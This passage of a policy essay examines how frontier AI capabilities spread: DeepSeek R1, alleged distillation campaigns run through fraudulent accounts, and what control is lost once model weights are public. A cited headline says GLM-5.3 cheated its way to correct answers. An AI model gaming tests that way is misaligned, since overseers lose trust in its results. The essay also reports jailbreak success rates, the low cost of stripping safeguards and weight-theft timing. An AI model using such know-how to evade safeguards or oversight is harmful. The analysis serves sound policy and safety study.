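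The Wire China argues that an earlier ban would have left DeepSeek with the H20. The H800 roughly matched the H100, which has 6.7 times the computing power of the H20. If raw computing power were the only constraint, V3's training run of about 57 days would have taken just over a year on the same number of H20s, or nearly 14,000 of them to finish on time. An earlier ban might have delayed V3 without preventing it, especially since DeepSeek could also rent chips from cloud companies.

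Amodei and Brookings disagree about whether a shortage of chips caused DeepSeek's efficiency. Amodei thought DeepSeek was not much more constrained than American companies and would have innovated anyway. But Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, complained that "our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips", and said Chinese companies needed four times the computing power to get the same results. The shortage may have encouraged some of the innovations, but DeepSeek's large stock of chips probably made it possible to test them.

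A fourth explanation is that DeepSeek copied OpenAI's outputs. Patel and colleagues believed this was partly true. DeepSeek denied copying o1's reasoning but acknowledged that V3's web data contained many answers written by OpenAI models. But copying is not needed to explain the main result. Guo and colleagues also trained a Qwen model that predated o1, so its training data could not have included o1's reasoning. Reinforcement learning alone raised its AIME 2024 score to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's finished version.

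These explanations are mostly compatible. Falling costs explain why V3 was affordable, the chips explain why DeepSeek in particular could build it, and the newness of reasoning models explains why R1 followed so quickly. The facts do not support the strongest version of the first reading, in which a poor newcomer beat the giants, because DeepSeek was a newcomer with perhaps a billion dollars' worth of chips. More organisations could afford this than the five to ten American firms Ball and Ramakrishnan counted, but the number is still limited.

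### What happened after R1

Other companies had released reasoning models before R1. In 2024, Alibaba's Qwen team released a preview of one that solved 50% of the AIME 2024 problems. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking a month before R1, and Patel and colleagues note that it was cheaper than R1 and did better on the three benchmarks Google reported. So even without DeepSeek, OpenAI was probably no longer the only company with a reasoning model.

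Publication then spread the method much further. By September 2025, R1 had 10.9 million downloads on Hugging Face, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the Nature paper, said that other labs' attempts to replicate R1 suggested the method could work without OpenAI's data. Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, thought R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models.

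The US government published its own assessment on September 30, 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1) with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model cost 35% less to use than V3.1 for similar performance.

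The announcement had a political purpose, and in it the Commerce Secretary declared that "American AI dominates". But CAISI has since reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026, was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks and was the most capable Chinese model it had tested.

V4 Pro got 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems, close to GPT-5.5's 100%, but only 32% on a set of difficult hacking challenges, where GPT-5.5 got 71%. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched American models that were two months old, whereas CAISI had measured a lag of eight months. These results suggest that DeepSeek had kept up on the kind of task that made R1 famous but had fallen further behind on some others.

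Amodei's prediction has therefore been only partly right. DeepSeek did not keep up with the leaders in every area, and Patel and colleagues had also expected lags to grow as companies scaled up reasoning. But the number of capable followers did not shrink, as later models from Moonshot and Z.ai show.

### The four conditions

The priority condition held, because OpenAI developed this kind of reasoning first and about four months passed before anyone published weights that matched o1. An official who watched only the leading American companies would have known that this capability was coming.

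The leading AI developers lost their exclusive hold on advanced mathematics and programming capabilities within months. First, a few other well-funded companies reproduced these capabilities. Then one of them, DeepSeek, published its model's weights and method, which brought similar skills within reach of people with a few thousand dollars. The leaders kept a clearer advantage in hacking and long software tasks, so R1 is weak evidence about how soon any given dangerous capability would spread.

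American regulators could not directly regulate DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou. Their main influence was over its access to chips, and it already had many. Regardless of location, V3's training compute was below the regulatory thresholds, at only a third of the European one and a thirtieth of the American one.

Developers lost nearly all leverage over people who ran R1 privately. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 gave unsafe responses to 85.9% of harmful requests when testers used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A separate filter on the company's servers cut this to 4.3%, mostly by refusing to answer, but people who download the weights have no such filter unless they build one. NIST found much the same with R1-0528, which complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. OpenAI still controlled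 how people used o1, but neither it nor a government acting through it could any longer control who used a model of that quality.

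## How much do followers depend on the leaders' own models?

DeepSeek-R1 showed that a follower can teach a model to reason without copying a leader's reasoning, but copying may still be quicker. American companies accuse several Chinese developers of distillation, which involves putting millions of questions to the American models and training on the answers. If followers need this help, leaders can partly control how soon they catch up by deciding who can use their models and what those models will answer.

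### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually stronger. The developer collects a set of prompts, sends them to the teacher and saves the responses. It usually throws out the bad ones, such as mathematical solutions that reach the wrong answer. It then trains the student to reproduce the rest, one token at a time. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the teacher's response, the training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to reduce

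−Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}),

where p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token. The sum is small when the student would probably have written the same response itself.

"Distillation" originally had a narrower meaning. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described training a student model to match all the probabilities a teacher model assigns, including those of the outputs the teacher doesn't choose. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that commercial interfaces do not reveal enough for that, so a rival has to work from the text alone.

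Text from a leader's model helps a follower much more if it includes the working. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes an experiment on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The model solved 3.4% of a set of school mathematics problems when trained only on questions and final answers, and 52–55% when trained on step-by-step solutions from small OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Some of that gain may come from learning how to lay out an answer. On a harder set, the step-by-step solutions raised its score from 11% to only 12–16%.

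Leading companies therefore show customers a summary of a model's reasoning and hide the rest. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek responded by asking Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished response.

A teacher can also help with reinforcement learning by grading the student's attempts against a list of criteria. DeepSeek used a checking program for R1, but a teacher can grade work that no program can check. The teacher can also write the practice tasks, and Anthropic reports that rivals used Claude for both purposes. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, doubts that the grading matters much, because grades from a model are unreliable and the strongest models are too expensive to use on that scale.

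Distillation costs less than discovery because the leader has already paid for the experiments that failed. The follower buys examples of the finished skill. Fortune (2026) gives the price of Anthropic's Fable as $50 per million output tokens, so 100 billion tokens would cost $5 million, and most models are cheaper. A company that has money but can't get enough chips can in effect rent the leader's chips. The company still has to work out how to use the data, because training on a strong model's outputs sometimes makes the follower's model worse.

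### What a student can learn

Early results were discouraging. In 2023 Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Human raters thought the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT, but more careful tests showed they had mainly learned its style. The models improved little on tasks the training examples didn't cover, and the researchers concluded that a better base model would help more than further imitation.

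Two years later the base models were much better. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues made a model called s1 by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning generated by a Google model. The fine-tuning roughly doubled Qwen's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. A thousand examples are too few to teach much mathematics, so Qwen must already have had most of the necessary ability, and the examples trained it to work through a problem at length.

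A student's size also limits what it can absorb. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares R1 with the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
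| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model nearly matches R1 on MATH but is 22 points behind on science questions, which depend more on knowledge. A rival that wants one narrow skill can therefore save far more by distilling than one that wants a good general model.

None of this shows whether a follower would do better by distilling or by running its own reinforcement learning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues compared the two on the same mathematics questions in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Reinforcement learning worked better for almost every model. For models of up to 3 billion parameters, the largest on which they had the resources to test the combination, distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone.

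The combination works because the methods improve different things. If a model solves a problem with probability q on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

Suppose a student model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. In a group of 16 attempts, the number DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, it has a 1.6% chance of succeeding even once, so it almost never gets a reward to learn from. If distillation raises its success rate to one in 20, that chance rises to 56%, and reinforcement learning can then make the successes reliable. Javaheri and colleagues found this pattern in their own models. Distillation did more to increase the share of problems a student could solve at least once in many attempts, while reinforcement learning did more to improve its accuracy on a single attempt. Their models were tiny by commercial standards and they tested only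 mathematics, but DeepSeek and other developers also alternate the two methods.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower reach the same general ability with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. This estimate rests partly on Olmo 3, an open model that beat similar-sized rivals after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was one of several improvements in Olmo 3, so it accounts for only part of that saving. Epoch AI also considers OpenAI's "mini" models, which are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only 56% of head-to-head comparisons, but the mini models do noticeably worse on some benchmarks, especially tests of factual recall.

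### The allegations

Suspicions about DeepSeek go back to 2024. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to the company taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface. On February 12, 2026, OpenAI wrote to the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, accusing DeepSeek employees of writing code to harvest the outputs of American models and of disguising their traffic to get around OpenAI's restrictions. Google has reported similar attempts on Gemini, and Mahmood, in written testimony to the same committee, names xAI as another accuser.

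On February 23, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. It said it had identified the companies from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. According to Anthropic, MiniMax was still collecting data when it was detected, and it switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

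The largest accusation followed in June. In a letter to two senators on June 10, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, or about 640,000 exchanges a day (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). Alibaba did not immediately respond to Freifeld's request for comment.

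By then the US government had taken up the complaint. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, issued a memorandum accusing Chinese entities of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop Kimi K3. He described an internal platform that let the company switch between ways of reaching American models, but did not explain how the government knew (CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). Moonshot did not reply to CyberScoop before publication. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman was more cautious, saying it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from OpenAI's (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)).

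China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation on July 27. Its *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) calls the American claims baseless and a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry also argued that Chinese models had come out too soon after the American ones to be copies of them.

The ministry has a good argument about timing in the case of K3 and Fable. Because of the export order in June, Fable had been available for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot released K3 on July 16, and Lambert thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3. But Moonshot could have learned from earlier Claude models, as Anthropic alleged in February, so the timing does not rule out distillation in general.

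### Theft, ordinary practice or commercial interest?

Some critics object more to the word "theft" than to the facts, because American developers trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that many commentators found Anthropic's February accusations hypocritical. Five months earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books.

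Distillation is also routine. Companies use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, and academics use it to build open ones. The American laboratory Thinking Machines generated some of the early post-training data for its Inkling model with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Fortune. Kratsios calls legitimate distillation vital to open innovation. He objects to large, covert campaigns, so the American government's distinction between legitimate and illegitimate distillation depends mainly on how a developer got access and how much it took. That distinction matters in court, but the same data is equally useful for training a student model however it was obtained.

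Anthropic also has money at stake. *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the finance scholar Jay Ritter, who thought the Alibaba affair might make investors doubt the company's future profits. A researcher at Fudan University presents the April memorandum as part of a new round of American technology controls. In a statement published by Anthropic in July, Dario Amodei answered the charge of self-interest by saying that the company had never sought a ban on open-weight models and that his main concern was authoritarian states gaining more powerful AI than America's. Anthropic's financial interest doesn't make its figures wrong, and OpenAI and Google describe similar behaviour, but outsiders cannot check the account data behind Anthropic's figures.

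### From exchanges to months

Even if every figure is right, a count of exchanges does not show how much sooner a follower caught up. An exchange might be a one-line answer or a long programming session. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens for each, which gives these volumes:

| Developer or dataset | Exchanges or examples | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (alleged) | 150,000 | 1.5–4 billion |
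| Moonshot (alleged) | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax (alleged) | 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba-linked operators (alleged) | 28.8 million | 290–720 billion |
| R1's outputs, used to train small Qwen and Llama models | 800,000 | 4 billion |

MiniMax allegedly collected almost 90 times as much data as DeepSeek. Interconnects judges that DeepSeek collected too little to have had any real effect on its next model, but that Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected enough to meaningfully improve their post-training. For comparison, Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of this kind of data.

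DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model the US government's testers had examined by the spring of 2026, even though MiniMax appears to have copied Claude much more than DeepSeek did. The comparison is not a fair test, since DeepSeek may have more chips, may also have used OpenAI's models, and may have avoided detection more often. MiniMax might also have been much further behind without Claude. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that Chinese progress is mostly copied.

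A small amount of data can still have a large effect. DeepSeek's alleged total may approach the amount of R1 output that greatly improved the small Qwen models, and s1 needed only 1,000 examples. But those models lacked a skill that the stronger model could demonstrate. DeepSeek could already train models to reason, so another 150,000 examples of reasoning would have helped it less. A leader's data is probably most valuable to a follower entering a new field, which is also when a regulator would most want to delay that follower.

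Epoch AI's guess about compute allows a rough estimate in months. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of s, the follower can afford a given capability earlier by

ln s / ln(a·p·g) years,

where a and p are again the yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency and compute per dollar, and g is the yearly growth in the follower's budget. Take s as 3 and p as 1.49. On a constant budget, the follower gains 8.8 months if a is 3 and 4.9 months if a is 10. If it triples its budget every year, it gains 5.1 or 3.5 months. Most estimates put open-weight models three to eight months behind, so losing the leaders' outputs entirely might roughly double the lag. That is probably too high, because the formula assumes the follower finds no substitute.

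Amodei thinks distillation can bring China within a few months of the American frontier but cannot bring it level. Interconnects agrees that overtaking is unlikely but considers it possible, because Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet once outperformed the larger Opus, whose outputs had helped to train Sonnet. It also doubts that distillation has had a large enough effect to show up in measurements of the lag.

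A direct test would be to train the same large base model twice on the same budget, once with the leader's outputs and once without, and measure how many months separate the results on a capability index. Javaheri and colleagues did something like this with small models, but no developer has published such a comparison at the frontier. Some Chinese models call themselves Claude, and researchers can identify the model whose outputs another was trained on by its characteristic words and phrases. These resemblances can suggest where training data came from, but not how much it helped.

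Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's outputs would probably be weaker at hacking than at other tasks. Kimi K3's weakness in hacking fits The Decoder's suggestion that Moonshot trained it on Claude's outputs, but Moonshot may also have spent less effort on hacking. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking than in general ability, so Z.ai evidently had another way to teach the skill, although earlier Claude models may have refused fewer hacking requests.

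### Access as a point of control

If followers depend on the leaders' outputs, a regulator can influence them through companies it already governs. It could require closed-model developers to verify customers, watch for coordinated accounts and share warnings. Anthropic says it already does all three and is working on ways to make outputs less useful for training. A developer could also limit a new model to selected customers or keep it private, but it would lose sales and the public would benefit less.

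None of these measures fully prevents distillation. Resellers replace banned accounts, and a rival's request for help with a proof looks much like a student's. Javaheri and colleagues found some defences that seem to work right after distillation but have almost no effect once the rival adds reinforcement learning. They recommend looking for patterns across many requests. According to Interconnects, it is almost impossible to stop distillation completely while companies sell access to their best models.

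Developers can protect a narrow dangerous subject more easily than general reasoning, because few honest customers need answers about it. A threat report by Anthropic (2026) includes one case of illicit distillation involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model. Javaheri and colleagues, citing the report, describe a rival that wanted to use Fable to improve its own model's hacking and was reportedly stopped by the safeguards. Such safeguards may delay a follower's model in biology more than in hacking, because laboratory skills are hard to train by trial and error and the follower needs good examples.

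Those examples do not have to come from the leader. Kratsios has suggested that models built on distillation will prove fragile as detection improves (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). But Interconnected, a blog on technology and China, expects only a temporary setback if Chinese companies can no longer distill, because they could pay for new data as American companies do. Independent laboratories would suffer more than large firms such as ByteDance, which have plenty of their own data.

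Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Researchers building open reasoning models have struggled to use the newest models as teachers, and sometimes a smaller one works better. Open-weight models are also easier to learn from, because anyone can run them privately and see their full reasoning. Restrictions on access may therefore delay the first follower to acquire a skill. Once that follower publishes its weights, later ones can use its model as their teacher, and the original leader can't stop them by closing their accounts.

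## What control remains once a model's weights are public?

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly every control that depends on running the model on its own servers. It can still decide what the model learns and when to publish the weights, but only before release.

| Control | Closed model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Access rules | The developer chooses its customers | Anyone can download the model |
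| Monitoring | The developer can watch every request | The developer sees only requests to its own hosted service |
| Filters on requests and answers | They run on every exchange | They run only where the host wants them |
| Bans | The developer can close an account | A banned user can run a copy |
| Updates | A new version can replace the old one for everyone | Users can keep the old version |
| Withdrawal | The developer can end all access | Existing copies keep working |
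| Refusal training | It stays in place, and the developer can repair weaknesses | It comes with the weights, but users can remove it |
| Gaps in the model's knowledge | They remain | They remain until someone fills them |

When CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, none of its questions passed through Z.ai, the model's developer. A criminal could run the model the same way. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but a developer that cannot see its users will struggle to enforce the ban. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which imposes almost no conditions.

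Whoever hosts an open-weight model can add their own filters. The French developer Mistral, for example, has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language, according to The Next Web. Using such a filter is voluntary, and although a hospital might well install one, someone planning an attack would not.

### How open-weight models respond to dangerous requests

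SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of offensive hacking tasks and a set of biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web reports that the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

CAISI's results were more mixed. It wrote 30 hacking requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI also gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, in which a model builds an attack over as many as 300 turns and no one states a criminal aim. GLM-5.2 refused none of them. Its safeguards therefore seem to depend heavily on users stating a malicious purpose, which may also explain SaferAI's result. CAISI left the model's refusal training intact, so the model will comply even more often if someone removes it.

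GLM-5.3 is more capable and seems no better protected. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200.

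That cost matters because GLM-5.3 nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests of building a browser attack. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and given it only to trusted defenders. Vonk reports that Mythos Preview built a complete attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine in 56 of 410 attempts, and GLM-5.3 did so in 50.

American open-weight models can be weak in this respect too. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which a cloud company commissioned, found that Claude Opus 4.8 resisted automated attacks much better than two Chinese models and Nvidia's Nemotron. Closed models are also vulnerable. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the developers of those models can fix such flaws for every user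 at once.

After a model's weights are released, its own limitations still restrict what people can do with it, at least for a time. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found that GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in a suite of long attack scenarios. It often completed an early stage but failed to carry that progress through the rest. But in October, Irregular recorded some successes by GLM-5.3 at multistage attacks, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

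The weak safeguards of open-weight models can help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 after a commercial model refused to help (SiliconANGLE, *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker*, 2026). Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thinks a system that can stop one such attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and hospitals can't adapt that quickly.

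So far there is little public evidence of serious harm. On October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to the model (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert takes this as a reason not to ban open models. The lack of reported attacks counts against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and an attacker who runs the model privately leaves no record with Z.ai. Victims may never learn whether the attacker used a model, or which one.

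### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Refusal training teaches a model not to use knowledge it still has. A developer could instead try to keep the model from learning it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text.

The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms associated with dangerous biology. It kept more than 90% of the documents without further review and sent any with at least two terms to a small language model, which judged whether the content was actually a problem. This second stage used less than 1% as much compute as training the main model. The strictest version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every document the search had flagged, about 8% of the pre-training collection.

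O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with questions on harmless facts that stand in for knowledge useful to a bioweapon maker. Multiple-choice tests can mislead, since always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, against 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and also used a version that showed no options, on which the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general knowledge or common sense.

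The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps. Earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

One of those defences is circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing whenever a forbidden subject comes up. It worked about as well as filtering until someone changed the weights. Further training quickly undid it, even on ordinary Wikipedia articles, so a company could remove the protection by accident while adapting a model to its own business. The same training did not affect filtered models.

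But 10,000 steps is not a high barrier. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands more at little extra cost. Their attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. They expect good training data to be harder to get, because the test questions and papers they used had cost over $200,000 to assemble, and genuinely dangerous material would need rarer expertise. Nobody yet knows how much of this data an attacker would need.

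Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. The filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied passages. This weakness may matter less if the information is easy to find, because the user could read it without the model. The larger worry is a model that can reason expertly about material its user found but did not understand.

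Filtering training data probably works better for some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents but does little to prevent general tendencies such as abusive language. Hacking looks hard to filter out because much of it is ordinary programming put to harmful use. Reinforcement learning may also restore what the filter removed.

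All of this evidence comes from small models that had no instruction training and were evaluated only on written tests. By the 6ND formula, training each one took about 2.3×10^22 FLOP, and training Kimi K2.5 took roughly 250 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology, but this worked no better than filtering alone and sometimes raised the models' test scores.

### Putting dangerous knowledge in removable modules

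Filtering the training data leaves a developer with one model that lacks the same knowledge for every user, including a vaccine laboratory that needs advanced virology. According to Anthropic, training a second model for the laboratory would be prohibitively expensive at the frontier. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) present a way to get both versions from a single training run. Most of them work at AE Studio, which developed the method with Anthropic.

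One method adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to each layer of the network for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, for instance, training mostly adjusts the virology module and often leaves the general weights unchanged. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in the module, and deleting the module removes most of that knowledge. A developer could publish the weights without the module and offer the complete model to vetted customers on its own servers.

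In the most realistic experiment, an 800-million-parameter model trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a subject's module worked nearly as well as never training on that subject, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore as in a filtered model. Because each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, one training run can produce 2^4, or 16, versions of the model. The method also worked better than filtering when half the training text had no subject label, which is closer to what a developer would face in practice.

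Roland and colleagues tested models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that the method became more effective with size. They compared a model whose module had been deleted with an ordinary model partway through training. A score of 0.5 on a subject means that the model predicts text about it as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. Larger models scored lower on the deleted subject, but they still predicted text about it better than smaller ones did. If a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of skill, a large enough one might reach that level even without the module.

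The method is further from use than filtering. Anthropic has not applied it to its production models, and the researchers have not yet worked out how to train a modular model to follow instructions.

These methods help only if developers use them, and Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set performance and safety standards. That would give some developers a reason to use these methods, but it would not stop others from publishing models without them.

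### Delaying the weights or holding back the best model

A developer can offer a model through its own service first and publish the weights later. Until then, it can still monitor users, fix problems or change its mind about publishing. Z.ai announced on August 14 that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. It used the time for tests with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on its own service on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27.

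Such delays are too short for much outside testing. The British and American institutes published a preliminary assessment of K3 four days before its weights were due, but CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came out on September 17, almost three weeks after Z.ai had planned to publish the weights. Neither developer committed to keeping the weights private if testers found something serious. *Beyond the Binary* proposes a stricter approach, in which how open a model is depends on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety.

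Dario Amodei wants mandatory testing for dangerous capabilities before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk reportedly covers only certain closed models. Open models seem to need such review more, since a closed model's developer can still act on testers' findings after release.

A developer can also publish only its smaller models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b with open weights and has kept its flagships closed. This requires no new technique, and the developer keeps every control over the withheld model unless someone steals it. But a small model can gain much of a large model's capability through distillation, and another developer may publish a model equivalent to the withheld one. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview still hold, yet within five months people could download a model almost as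 good at building attacks.

### What it costs to run a published model

After release, the main obstacle to using a large model is hardware. A model with N parameters, each stored in b bits, takes up

M = N × b / 8 bytes,

and all of this should fit in the chips' fast memory if the model is to run at a useful speed. Mixture-of-experts designs save arithmetic but not memory, because any part of the network may be needed for the next token. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with 8-bit weights, as Z.ai itself seems to, after checking that this did not significantly reduce its scores. Compressing a model to 4 bits halves the memory again but may cost some quality.

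The table gives the minimum number of chips needed to hold the weights alone. Running a model takes additional memory for the text it is processing. An H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, and a top consumer graphics card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32.

| Model | Parameters | H200 chips, 8-bit weights | Consumer cards, 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen model | 32 billion | 1 | 1 |
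| GLM-5.3 | 320 billion | 3 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 8 | 16 |
| Illustrative flagship | 2 trillion | 15 | 32 |

H200s usually come in servers of eight, so the two-trillion-parameter model would need two servers. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, 16 cost $48 an hour, or about $420,000 a year. A company whose 1,000 employees share the model would pay about $420 a year per employee. An individual who wants it running privately all year would pay the full amount, even though the chips would be idle most of the time. Hosting costs therefore slow the spread to individuals much more than to companies, governments and organised criminals.

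Individuals can avoid the cost by paying a host for each request. One attempt at AISI's simulated network attack, using 100 million tokens, would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at their developers' advertised prices, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 (AISI used other hosts, so its costs may have differed). But the host can see and refuse the requests, which restores some of the control lost when the weights were published.

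Someone with a single target does not need a server for a year, and 16 chips cost $1,152 for a day at the same assumed price. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October test in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack. Hardware costs therefore deter casual users and limit how many attacks someone with little money can run, but they will not stop a determined attacker from attempting a few.

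Even the need for expensive hardware offers less protection as small models improve. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. The best open-weight models of any size lag the frontier by three to eight months on most estimates, so the hardware requirement might add four to nine months before people can run a new capability at home.

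That is a rough guide, because the two lags come from different methods and general performance may not predict a particular dangerous skill. A capability that needs a lot of specialised knowledge could take more than a year to reach a home computer, because small models recall facts less well. A capability that needs a long chain of correct steps could also take more than a year.

### Stolen weights

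A developer can also lose these controls if someone steals the weights. The filters and monitoring that protect a closed model mostly run outside it, so a thief would get the model without most of them. There would also be no capability lag, because the thief would have the leader's current model instead of a follower's later imitation. Filtering the training data could limit the damage, and so could modular training if the developer stored any sensitive modules separately.

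The size of the file gives developers some protection against theft. A trillion-parameter model with 8-bit weights is a terabyte. Copying it takes a little over two hours at one gigabit a second, but more than nine days if the developer limits outgoing traffic to ten megabits a second, which gives the developer far more time to notice the theft. An insider with physical access to the servers could get around such a limit.

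The people who leaked Meta's first LLaMA model posted it publicly, so the leak soon became widely known. A government or criminal group that stole a frontier model would have good reason to keep quiet, so regulators might keep treating the developer as the only one who had it.

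## What keeps the frontier in a few hands?

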